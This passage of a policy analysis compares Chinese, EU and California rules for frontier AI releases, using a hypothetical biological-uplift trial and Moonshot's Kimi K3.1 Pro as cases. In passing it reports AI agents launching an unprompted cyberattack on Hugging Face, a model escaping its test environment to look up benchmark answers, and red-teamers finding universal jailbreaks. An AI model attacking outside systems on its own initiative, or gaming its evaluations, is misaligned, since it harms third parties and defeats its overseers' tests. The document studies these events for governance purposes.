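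These rules also mainly concern an operator's own network. If the victim were a Chinese platform, the platform would more obviously be the one required to report the attack. The laboratory's clearest duty would be to report any damage the agents did to its own systems on the way out, which OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 does not address. If the agents attacked a foreign company and did little damage at home, the laboratory could plausibly argue that it had nothing to report.

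The Cybersecurity Law does prohibit breaking into other people's networks, and the police could investigate. The laboratory would answer that it had neither ordered nor expected the attack. The law does not say how to treat an intrusion that an AI agent starts by itself. Officials could still summon the head of the laboratory, but they would first have to learn of the attack, perhaps from the victim, as OpenAI did.

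## What each regime requires before a dangerous model is released

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, officials could only react. They have more options if a developer finds a danger in its own tests before releasing the model. The developer's obligations then depend mainly on whether the law requires mitigation or only disclosure.

### A model that helps novices

Suppose a Chinese laboratory has trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to sell access to it in China, Europe and California. The laboratory's revenue makes it a large developer under SB 53. Before release, it recruits 60 people with no training in biology and asks them to make a harmless microbe using steps similar to those for making a dangerous pathogen. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model with its safeguards switched off.

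In the internet group, 4 of 30 people succeed (13%), and in the model group, 15 of 30 do (50%). Evaluators call the difference, here 37 percentage points, "uplift". With so few participants, the true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 58 points, but even 15 would be serious.

The laboratory then trains the model to refuse such requests, adds filters and repeats the trial with 30 new people. Five succeed (17%), about as many as with the internet alone. This is encouraging, but a trial this small cannot rule out a remaining uplift of about 20 percentage points. Reducing the margin of error to five points would require roughly 400 people in each group. Meanwhile, after 300 hours of work, testers the laboratory hired to attack the safeguards have found a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the refusals on almost any question.

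### The decision in steps

In the table, "binding" means the law itself imposes the duty. "Promise" means the law requires the company to keep a commitment it wrote itself. "Advisory" means ignoring the text has no direct consequences.

| Step | Framework 3.0 | Chinese filing | Article 55 and the Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Advisory: test for safety throughout development | Binding: a safety assessment. Advisory: its method, which has no weapons test | Binding: state-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial tests | Promise: the tests in the company's framework |
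| Judge the result | Advisory: grade the risk by setting, intelligence and scale | Advisory: pass marks for content only | Binding: assess the risk. Advisory: use the company's own risk tiers | Promise: the company's own thresholds |
| Add safeguards | Advisory: match measures to the grade | Advisory: keyword filters and refusals | Binding: mitigate the risk and protect the weights | Promise: the safeguards in the company's framework |
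| Tell someone | Advisory: risk warning and emergency response | Binding: submit the assessment to the CAC | Binding: notify the Commission of the model. Advisory: send a full model report | Binding: publish a summary of the risk assessment |
| Release or hold back | Advisory: "timely measures" against grave risks | Binding: no public launch before filing is complete | Binding: no release without adequate mitigation | Promise: hold back if the company's framework requires it |

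The Code's entries count as advisory because companies may refuse to sign it, but unlike the Framework's entries, they describe ways to meet binding duties under Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

**Testing.** Only Article 55 clearly obliges the laboratory to run this trial or an equally informative one. For a Chinese filing, it could test the model with questions about politics and discrimination instead, and SB 53 requires the trial only if the laboratory's published framework promises one. Some Chinese developers test for such dangers anyway. The Shanghai AI Lab, working with Concordia AI, requires tests of extreme-risk capabilities before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. This is the Shanghai AI Lab's own policy, so the CAC could not penalise it for skipping a test.

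**Judging the result** is harder, because no legislator has said how much uplift is too much. The evaluator METR proposes a threshold in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that follow the Code. A model reaches METR's risk tier if its expert-level guidance makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. As a practical test, METR compares a model's scores on biology benchmarks with those of three models from 2025 whose developers had already taken precautions. A model that scores about as high is presumed to have reached the tier unless better evidence, such as a laboratory trial with novices, suggests otherwise, and in this case the trial confirms the danger.

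The three grading factors in TC260's Framework could produce a different answer. A general chatbot would score low on setting because most people use it for harmless tasks, but its intelligence and number of users might still raise the grade. The laboratory would have to decide how to weigh the factors, and its trial with novices does not clearly fit any of them.

The regimes differ most on **safeguards**. For a model in this tier, METR's template would require the company to verify customers' identities before letting them use the model for advanced biology, monitor use, filter questions and answers, and keep the weights private. It also asks for evidence that thousands of hours of attacks have not produced a universal jailbreak. The laboratory's safeguards failed after 300 hours, so it could not yet release the model under this template.

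METR points out that the Code does not prescribe these measures, and a rival might write a framework that requires only 200 hours of attacks. The rival could release an equally dangerous model with equally weak filters. It would have followed its own framework, as SB 53 requires, but the AI Office could object under Article 55 that 200 hours is too few and that the risk remains.

Version 2.0 of the Framework advises keeping weapons-related material out of the training data, but this model has already been trained, so the laboratory would have to retrain it to follow that advice. Sheehan and Singer regard version 2.0 as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably acquire knowledge with both peaceful and military uses during training.

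**Disclosure** is a legal duty in California and Europe, but the recipients and the level of detail differ. SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary, from which it may remove sensitive details. Companies that follow the Code send the AI Office a full report. In China, the CAC receives the filing report, which need not mention the trial. TC260 published a guide to AI emergency response in September 2025, with a method for classifying and grading incidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the guide does not explicitly address frontier risks. The guide is also limited to incidents, and a worrying test result is not yet an incident.

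Of the three, only China has a procedure that blocks a public launch until an official is satisfied, but the published tests would not reveal the danger to that official. The EU's AI Office would know much more and could order the laboratory to restrict or withdraw the model, but the laboratory does not need its approval before release. California could not block the release or order the model restricted or withdrawn, and could only seek a penalty afterwards if the laboratory broke its commitments.

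### If the company has published no threshold

Suppose the laboratory's public framework contains a general commitment to safety but does not say what level of biological capability would be unacceptable.

The laboratory's duties under Article 55 stay the same, because the duty to mitigate does not depend on a published threshold. If the laboratory has signed the Code, it has also departed from the Code, which requires signatories to set risk tiers for biological weapons. METR has companies define at least one tier above what their models can already do. The laboratory's model has passed METR's first tier, so the laboratory would need a second, such as one for models that could bring experts up to the level of a state weapons programme.

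SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, so the attorney general could argue that the laboratory's framework is incomplete. But the remedy would be to revise the framework. The laboratory could add a threshold that its model does not reach, publish its reasons and release the model. A smaller developer would not need a framework.

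The missing threshold affects neither Chinese filing, which does not require one, nor the Framework's advice, which does not depend on a company's own policy.

Many AI developers have no detailed safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve that have published one, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but none from mainland China. Concordia AI reported in early 2025 that 17 Chinese companies had endorsed a set of AI safety commitments. These commitments are also voluntary, and China has no counterpart to California's SB 53 that would make them legal duties.

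### If the model stays inside the company

If the laboratory cancels the launch and lets only its own researchers use the model, the main danger is that someone steals the weights. Few of the researchers are likely to want a pathogen, but a thief could remove the safeguards and get the model's full help in making one.

China's filing requirement no longer applies. The Cybersecurity Law still requires the laboratory to protect its network, and its ethics committee might have to review the project, but neither rule limits biological capability. The Framework's research and development guidelines fit the situation well, but they are advisory.

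In Europe, the laboratory probably has no obligations under Article 55 if it never intended to put the model on the market. If it has only postponed the launch, the Commission could argue that the duty to address risks from "development" already applies. The Code is clearer than the statute on this point. Under METR's template, which is based on the Code, a company may continue to develop or use a model only if the risk is acceptable, whether or not it sells the model. Before developing a model in the biological tier, the company must have security that can stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights.

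SB 53 covers this case most explicitly, but only the state receives the summaries of risk from internal use, so the public may never hear of the trial. The state might not hear of it either, because the laboratory could honestly assess the risk from its own staff as low and focus on that risk.

Article 55 therefore gives the strongest protection if the laboratory sells the model, but possibly none if it does not. SB 53 applies in both cases but lets the company set the level of safety.

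### The case for disclosure

Management-based regulation requires companies to plan for a risk but lets them choose the measures. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) distinguishes this approach from rules that prescribe a technology, such as a particular filter on a chimney, and rules that prescribe a result, such as a maximum amount of smoke. Management-based rules are useful when companies differ too much for one technology to suit them all and the result is too hard to measure.

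Biological risk fits that description because the result that matters is the number of attacks a model makes possible, and nobody can measure that before release. By contrast, GB/T 45654, the standard for Chinese filing, prescribes results, such as refusing 95% of forbidden questions. This works only because an examiner can count refusals.

Supporters of disclosure argue that an official would probably write a bad rule without knowing what the laboratory knows: that 15 of 30 novices succeeded, how hard its testers tried and which safeguards it considered too expensive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that Governor Newsom convened, cites the history of tobacco, where companies knew more about the harm than the public did and concealed what they knew. A duty to publish would have made the debate about that harm public much earlier.

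Fixed measures also go out of date. METR's template is from August 2025, and its biological tier refers to three models that were at the frontier then. METR can revise the template quickly, but if a legislature had put those benchmarks into a statute, companies would still be measuring new models against them, even if better tests existed. A list of required safeguards would also become outdated, since a new kind of jailbreak can make an older filter useless.

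Public disclosure also lets people outside the regulator act. A watchdog group, not the attorney general, first accused OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex. Biologists could criticise the laboratory's trial, insurers could raise its premiums, and legislators could use its report to write a stricter law.

But disclosure only helps if someone can act on it. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011) argues that it usually fails because people do not read the information, do not understand it or cannot use it to make a better decision. The book is mainly about consumers and patients, who face long forms about loans or operations. Readers of frontier safety reports are mostly specialists, so the first two problems are smaller. The third is worse, because a borrower can refuse a bad loan, but switching to another chatbot would not protect anyone from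 an epidemic that a model helped cause.

Biological risks are harder to disclose because malicious users would learn from a detailed report which model to try and perhaps what to ask. SB 53 sensibly lets companies redact such material, so the public will often learn less about the most dangerous models than about others.

Private disclosure to the government avoids this problem. GCSP describes a June 2026 US executive order that directs federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The scheme focuses on cybersecurity and rules out licensing. The government could learn considerably more about a model this way, but the developer would still decide whether to join and whether to release the model.

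### The case for mitigation

The main argument for a mitigation duty is that the laboratory chooses the risk but other people bear it. The laboratory earns more revenue for each month that it releases a model early. If a customer uses the model to cause an epidemic, most of the victims will have no connection to the laboratory. A disclosure duty leaves the release decision with the laboratory, which has good reason to accept more risk than its potential victims would.

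If the laboratory promised in its framework only to "consider" biological uplift, it could report the 37 points accurately and release the model without any safeguards. Of the two laws, only the EU AI Act, under Article 55, would clearly forbid this.

Disclosure also works slowly. A company publishes, critics object, and the company or the legislature eventually changes something. This process is acceptable when early mistakes are small and correctable, but poorly suited to a pathogen or to model weights that anyone can download and nobody can recall.

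The AI Office can test the model itself and decide that the laboratory's acceptance criteria were too generous, whereas California's attorney general has to take the company's criteria as given and ask whether it followed them. But providers write their own criteria under the Code too, so a passive AI Office would leave the decision with the laboratory.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether regulators can judge a safety case better than the company that wrote it, or at least well enough to spot a bad one. Waiting has little benefit if they can, but if they can't, a duty to mitigate risks produces paperwork, and the case for collecting information first is stronger. Regulators seem well placed to judge biological risks, because governments already employ people who understand pathogens. Governments have much less experience in judging whether a model would try to escape control.

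A mitigation duty may also lead a nervous company to block all the knowledge that could help a novice make a pathogen, even though much of it also helps students and vaccine researchers. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a better internal market and wider use of trustworthy AI among its objectives, so excessive refusals would work against them. Identity checks are a reasonable compromise, since they let a company open the blocked functions to hospitals and universities.

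Refusals and identity checks do not work for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals and need not show identification. METR therefore rules out open release in its biological tier. Several Chinese laboratories have businesses that depend on publishing weights. For them, a serious mitigation duty, unlike a disclosure duty, could amount to a ban on releasing their best models in the usual way.

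Duties to disclose and duties to mitigate can be combined. Article 55 of the EU AI Act depends on both, because the AI Office can judge a company's mitigation only if the company reports its evidence. California could keep its public frameworks and add a minimum standard of mitigation for a few widely agreed dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

### Demanding advice that nobody can enforce

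In some respects, the Framework calls for more mitigation than SB 53 does. TC260 tells its readers to take timely measures against risks that endanger national security or "human survival and development" (人类生存发展), and to match safeguards to the grade of risk. SB 53 requires no particular safeguard. A laboratory that followed the Framework conscientiously would probably be safer than one that did only what SB 53 requires.

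In the interview carried by 华侨网, the law scholar Wen Yuheng described a "dynamic balance" in which safeguards are meant to rise and fall with the risk. Wen argued that this need not hold back innovation, because an unsafe product that does great damage is not a real advance. On this view, the laboratory with a 37-point uplift should face very heavy requirements.

Chinese officials present the Framework as part of their answer to this danger. On 15 September 2026, a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assessed the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons. According to TMTPost, spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China took AI's risks seriously and pointed to version 3.0 of the Framework, published the day before. Guo did not mention a test that developers must pass.

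Official interest in the subject seems to be growing. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the government's arms control white paper flagged the combination of AI with dual-use chemicals but did not address other ways AI could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy then published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a report on the misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state groups, with a chapter on what countries can do about it at home. By September 2026, *AI Safety in China* was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from AI in biology.

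One reason to discount the Framework's demands is that they require companies to act on risk but don't specify how much they must do. "Timely measures" could mean cancelling the release or adding a warning, and a company that did very little could still say that it had matched its measures to its own estimate of the risk.

The other is that advice is easy to write, because companies have little reason to lobby hard against something they don't have to follow. California's legislators, by contrast, weakened SB 53 under industry pressure before passing it. The history of China's filing standard is consistent with this, since TC260's early warning about biological weapons never became part of the assessment. If it had, the laboratory in the example might have had to show the CAC its trial before launching in China.

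## Whether binding rules change more than non-binding ones

Companies can ignore advice, but a binding rule can also leave their conduct as it was. A rule's bite is how far it changes what developers do, and there are three kinds of evidence for it:

- releases that a developer delayed, altered or cancelled
- sanctions that an authority imposed
- safety tests that a developer ran and published, and would otherwise have skipped

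It is hard to tell whether a binding rule changed what a company did. Suppose a company published a test for biological risks in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. The statute made a difference only if the company would not have published the test anyway, and nobody can observe what it would have done. The best available evidence is the company's own earlier behaviour and the behaviour of similar companies that the rule doesn't cover.

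*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) gives another reason to look beyond whether a rule is binding. It treats hardness as a matter of degree on three scales: how strongly a rule obliges, how precise it is, and how much power it gives a third party to interpret and apply it. The paper is about international agreements, but the scales also fit AI rules. SB 53 imposes strong obligations but leaves companies to supply most of the detail. The Chinese filing standard is formally voluntary, but it is very precise, and the CAC decides whether each filing is complete. The voluntary standard could plausibly change company behavior more than SB 53 does.

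### The case for legal form

A company can drop a voluntary promise whenever it wants. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

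A statute can help because the company cannot repeal it and because it also binds competitors, so a careful developer has less reason to fear losing customers to a careless one. Article 55 of the EU AI Act works this way for everyone who sells a large enough model in Europe. California's SB 53 does so only in part, because each company writes its own promises.

Binding rules also let employees report breaches, watchdogs allege them and attorneys general sue over them, although California based its suit against OpenAI mainly on older law. The EU's AI Office could send formal requests when it found voluntary answers insufficient. China's Framework is not binding, so an engineer whose employer ignores its advice on deceptive models has no breach to report.

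Some evidence suggests that deadlines matter. According to the Future of Life Institute, five American developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as the American and European compliance dates approached. It is less clear whether the frameworks also improved.

### What the Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, it gathered public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026 and sorted them under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, then graded the companies from A+ to F, and the Institute averaged their grades.

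Two of the domains are especially relevant. "Safety frameworks" covers how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks. "Risk assessment" covers how the company tested its current models, including dangerous-capability tests, trials with human novices and outside testing before release. The table adds grades from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

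| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Frameworks, winter 2025 | Frameworks, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D+ | D | D- |
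| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | Not graded | F | F |

The framework grades of the five American companies showed no general improvement between the two editions, although SB 53 took effect in that time. Anthropic's and Meta's grades rose, Google DeepMind's and xAI's fell, and OpenAI's stayed the same. These are small changes in an average of expert opinions, so they don't mean much, but they give no support to the case for binding rules that American companies' lead in both domains seems to offer.

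One explanation is that the experts wanted things the law does not require. They complained that the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. SB 53 requires neither numerical thresholds nor audits, so a company could comply fully and still get a poor grade.

Mistral's result is harder to reconcile with the view that legal form matters most. It is a French company that signed the EU's Code of Practice in full, yet it came last in the index. But the Code requires companies with sufficiently large models to send a framework to the AI Office, not to publish it, so an index based on public information will miss some of what EU law achieves. The Commission also could not fine anyone until two months after the Institute stopped collecting evidence.

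All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, and none had published a safety framework. In December 2025, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had indicated that it was working on a plan for existential risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Six months later, the reviewers were still asking it for a framework. The reviewers wrote that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected China's regulatory environment rather than leadership by the companies.

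Chinese industry insiders object to such comparisons, arguing in The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026) that Chinese companies reduce risks in their own way and should not be judged from a Western perspective. The objection is partly valid for content safety, because companies give their test results to the CAC and the public never sees them. It is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen is equally dangerous in any culture. Z.ai was the only one of the three to answer the Institute's survey, which gave companies a chance to describe unpublished work.

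Concordia AI tests models itself on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, so its results depend less on what companies choose to publish. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. These trends provide little evidence that any of the regimes is working, but models were also becoming more capable, so the indices could rise even if the rules were helping.

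### The case for control over market entry

An official who can keep a product off the market can put pressure on a company without first winning a lawsuit. The Chinese filing procedure, which Concordia AI likens to licensing, can change a great deal of conduct while producing few sanctions, because companies adjust their chatbots before they apply. Counting fines would therefore understate the procedure's effect, and would overstate the effect of a rule that companies constantly break and pay small fines for breaking.

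The clearest case of a government interrupting a frontier model's release comes from the United States. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, days after their release, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order followed a report from Amazon that researchers had got around Mythos 5's guardrails. The Future of Life Institute says similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol.

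No AI statute gave the Commerce Department this power, and it relied on general export law instead. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as novel the department's claims that an AI model is an item under that law and that giving someone access to it is an export. A court might have rejected either claim, but the release had already stopped. No comparable result under SB 53 or the EU AI Act is publicly known yet.

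China is now building a similar control. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. While the list is still a draft, companies must register before exporting anything on it, as Xinhua reported. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, passes on an account from a social media channel linked to state television. A large model falls under the controls if it meets any of three tests:

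1. its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in SB 53
2. it has more than 2 trillion parameters
3. it ranks among the ten most capable in the world

The draft would restrict exports of models trained on "important data", regardless of size, and ban exports of those trained on "core data". The controls exclude access through an app or an API, so they mainly apply to transfers of the model itself. Officials would therefore have some control over releases of weights, which the filing procedure probably does not cover.

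Chinese authorities have so far applied the licensing requirement lightly. Open-source releases qualify for automatic licences, which the commerce ministry says will be granted almost as soon as a company applies. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registration within six days of the announcement, which is hardly enough time for a serious test of dangerous capabilities. A column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concluded that Beijing was letting the flow of open models continue while making clear that it could stop it.

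Control over market entry addresses only the risks that officials check for. A review of data and computing power will not reveal that a model helps novices make pathogens. Detecting that takes expertise, which the agency in charge may not have. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions, and that China has a similar problem among its many ministries and agencies.

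### The industry commitments of December 2024

If company choice and reputation explain most behaviour, their effect should be visible in voluntary commitments. In May 2024, AI companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks, to define which risks they would consider intolerable and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model. Few Chinese companies took part at first, and the best-known Chinese commitments began with that gap. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025), the organisers had approached several Chinese companies, whose absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. More had joined by February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

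Meanwhile, in December 2024, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, announced a separate set of commitments through the AI industry alliance that it leads. Seventeen Chinese companies endorsed them, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek. In the summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, signatories undertake to:

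- set up teams for safety and risk management
- test their models rigorously
- protect data and infrastructure
- be more transparent
- support safety research

A company can keep most of these promises without changing a release. For example, "rigorous" testing could mean a month of work by biologists or the content tests the company already runs for its filing. The Seoul text is more demanding because it calls for a published framework and limits beyond which a company would stop.

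AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it also called compliance elsewhere patchy. The later editions of the Safety Index are consistent with this finding, since the Chinese companies they cover still had not published a framework.

The record on the Chinese commitments is harder to interpret. Their sponsors repeated them at the World AI Conference in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, and AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. Its absence may matter less than it seems to, because the second round was reportedly a work plan for the alliance, not a new pledge, and DeepSeek was reportedly among the companies that disclosed that month how they had carried out the first pledge. But the companies were reporting on their own compliance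 with vague promises, so their disclosures were unlikely to show any failures.

CAICT has since added a form of pressure that does not depend on companies' descriptions of themselves. In 2026 it invited companies to register their models for safety assessments, after which it issues certificates and publicises the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The assessments cover the safety of coding models, among other things. Concordia AI reported that an earlier round of tests by a major state-affiliated think tank had found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. As with most voluntary certificates, a company that expects to do badly can stay away. If large customers began to ask for a certificate, companies without one would risk losing their business.

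Official warnings can also spread quickly without legal force. After Chinese security agencies warned about the AI agent OpenClaw in 2026, a Ministry of State Security guide to using it safely became a popular topic on the social network RedNote, with more than a million views, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. TC260 followed with a draft practice guide on installing, running and removing the agent. The warnings clearly got attention, but page views don't measure how many users changed their settings.

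### Why Moonshot trimmed Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot announced its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. To limit its hacking ability, Moonshot had removed cyber-related material from the training data and the reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding material, as Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

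Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot had noticed the model's ability to exploit software flaws rising steadily during training. To measure the effect of the removal, Moonshot tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives scores for two other open models.

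| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal raised the share of tasks that the model failed from 9.5% to 19%, but left about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. An attacker could download DeepSeek's model and get slightly better results, or perhaps train the missing skills back into Moonshot's. The effect on public safety was probably small, but the removal still counts by the measure used here, because Moonshot altered a release and published a test that it could have kept private.

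It is much harder to find a rule that made Moonshot do this.

| Rule | Did it require the removal? |
|---|---|
| The Framework | No. It advises companies to match safeguards to the risk, without legal force |
| Filing | No. The published tests do not measure hacking ability |
| Draft export controls | Not yet. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities |
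| Article 55 | Possibly some mitigation, if the model is above the EU threshold and on the EU market, but not this measure |
| SB 53 | Only if Moonshot is a large developer under the statute and had promised it in its framework |

The ministries published the draft export controls only a week before the launch. Moonshot had to remove the data before or during training, so it almost certainly made that decision before the draft came out. It may still have expected the controls, since Reuters had reported in July that Beijing was considering restrictions on advanced models. K3.1 Pro has roughly 3 trillion parameters, above the draft's threshold of 2 trillion, so Moonshot has good reason not to look like an exporter of hacking tools.

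Moonshot's stated reason is that it does not want its open weights to advance the absolute frontier of cyber capability. Maier reports that Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. Because this principle is relative to closed models, Moonshot can release a more dangerous open model next year without breaking it if the closed models improve. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders check old software that nobody else is examining.

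Reputation probably mattered too. British and American government testers had jointly evaluated K3 and found that it assisted with exploit development and attacks without resistance, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In August K3 drew more criticism after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. The White House had also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. A company that wants foreign customers could reasonably decide to address at least one of these complaints.

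The decision supports the view that companies act for their own reasons, though government actions were among those reasons. The British and American testers had no power over Moonshot, but their published findings may have done more to change its next model than any binding rule did.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Supporters of regulation can answer that voluntary restraint fails under pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, blamed companies' poor grades in 2025 on a lack of regulation. In the meantime, the Institute uses its Index to create reputational pressure against the profit motive, according to its two-page summary, *AI Safety Index* (2026). No company has scored above a C+ in four editions, so this pressure also has limits.

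SB 53 has applied for only eleven months, and the Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 for only four. No fine has been made public in either place, so there is little evidence yet of how companies will behave once one of them has paid a fine.

Anthropic and OpenAI had safety frameworks before any law required them, so SB 53 cannot explain their lead over Chinese companies. The companies that had done least before the law are a better test of its effect. SB 53 also applies to xAI, but the reviewers found no procedure there that linked crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

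In China the main problem is secrecy. The CAC does not publish refusals, so it could have held back a model over a dangerous capability without outsiders knowing. Such a refusal would be the strongest evidence in any of the three jurisdictions that the rules affect what companies do. A period without visible intervention does not prove that officials are satisfied. *High Wire* (2024), law professor Angela Huyue Zhang's study of how China regulates its technology companies, describes swings between lenience and sudden, harsh intervention. Companies that remember the last crackdown may be more cautious than the current rules require.

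With those reservations, control over the release of models has produced the most change, whether or not it was based on an AI statute. The only clear public example involving catastrophic risk is the American export order. No authority in China, the EU or California has publicly stopped or altered the release of a frontier model because of what the model could help someone do. Statutes have done more for disclosure, and their main advantage may appear only with time, because companies find them harder to back out of than non-binding rules.

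Moonshot's next model will be a useful test of that advantage, because the company could leave the hacking material in without disclosing it. A large developer in California that had committed to removing such material in its framework could also drop the practice, but it would have to publish the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.
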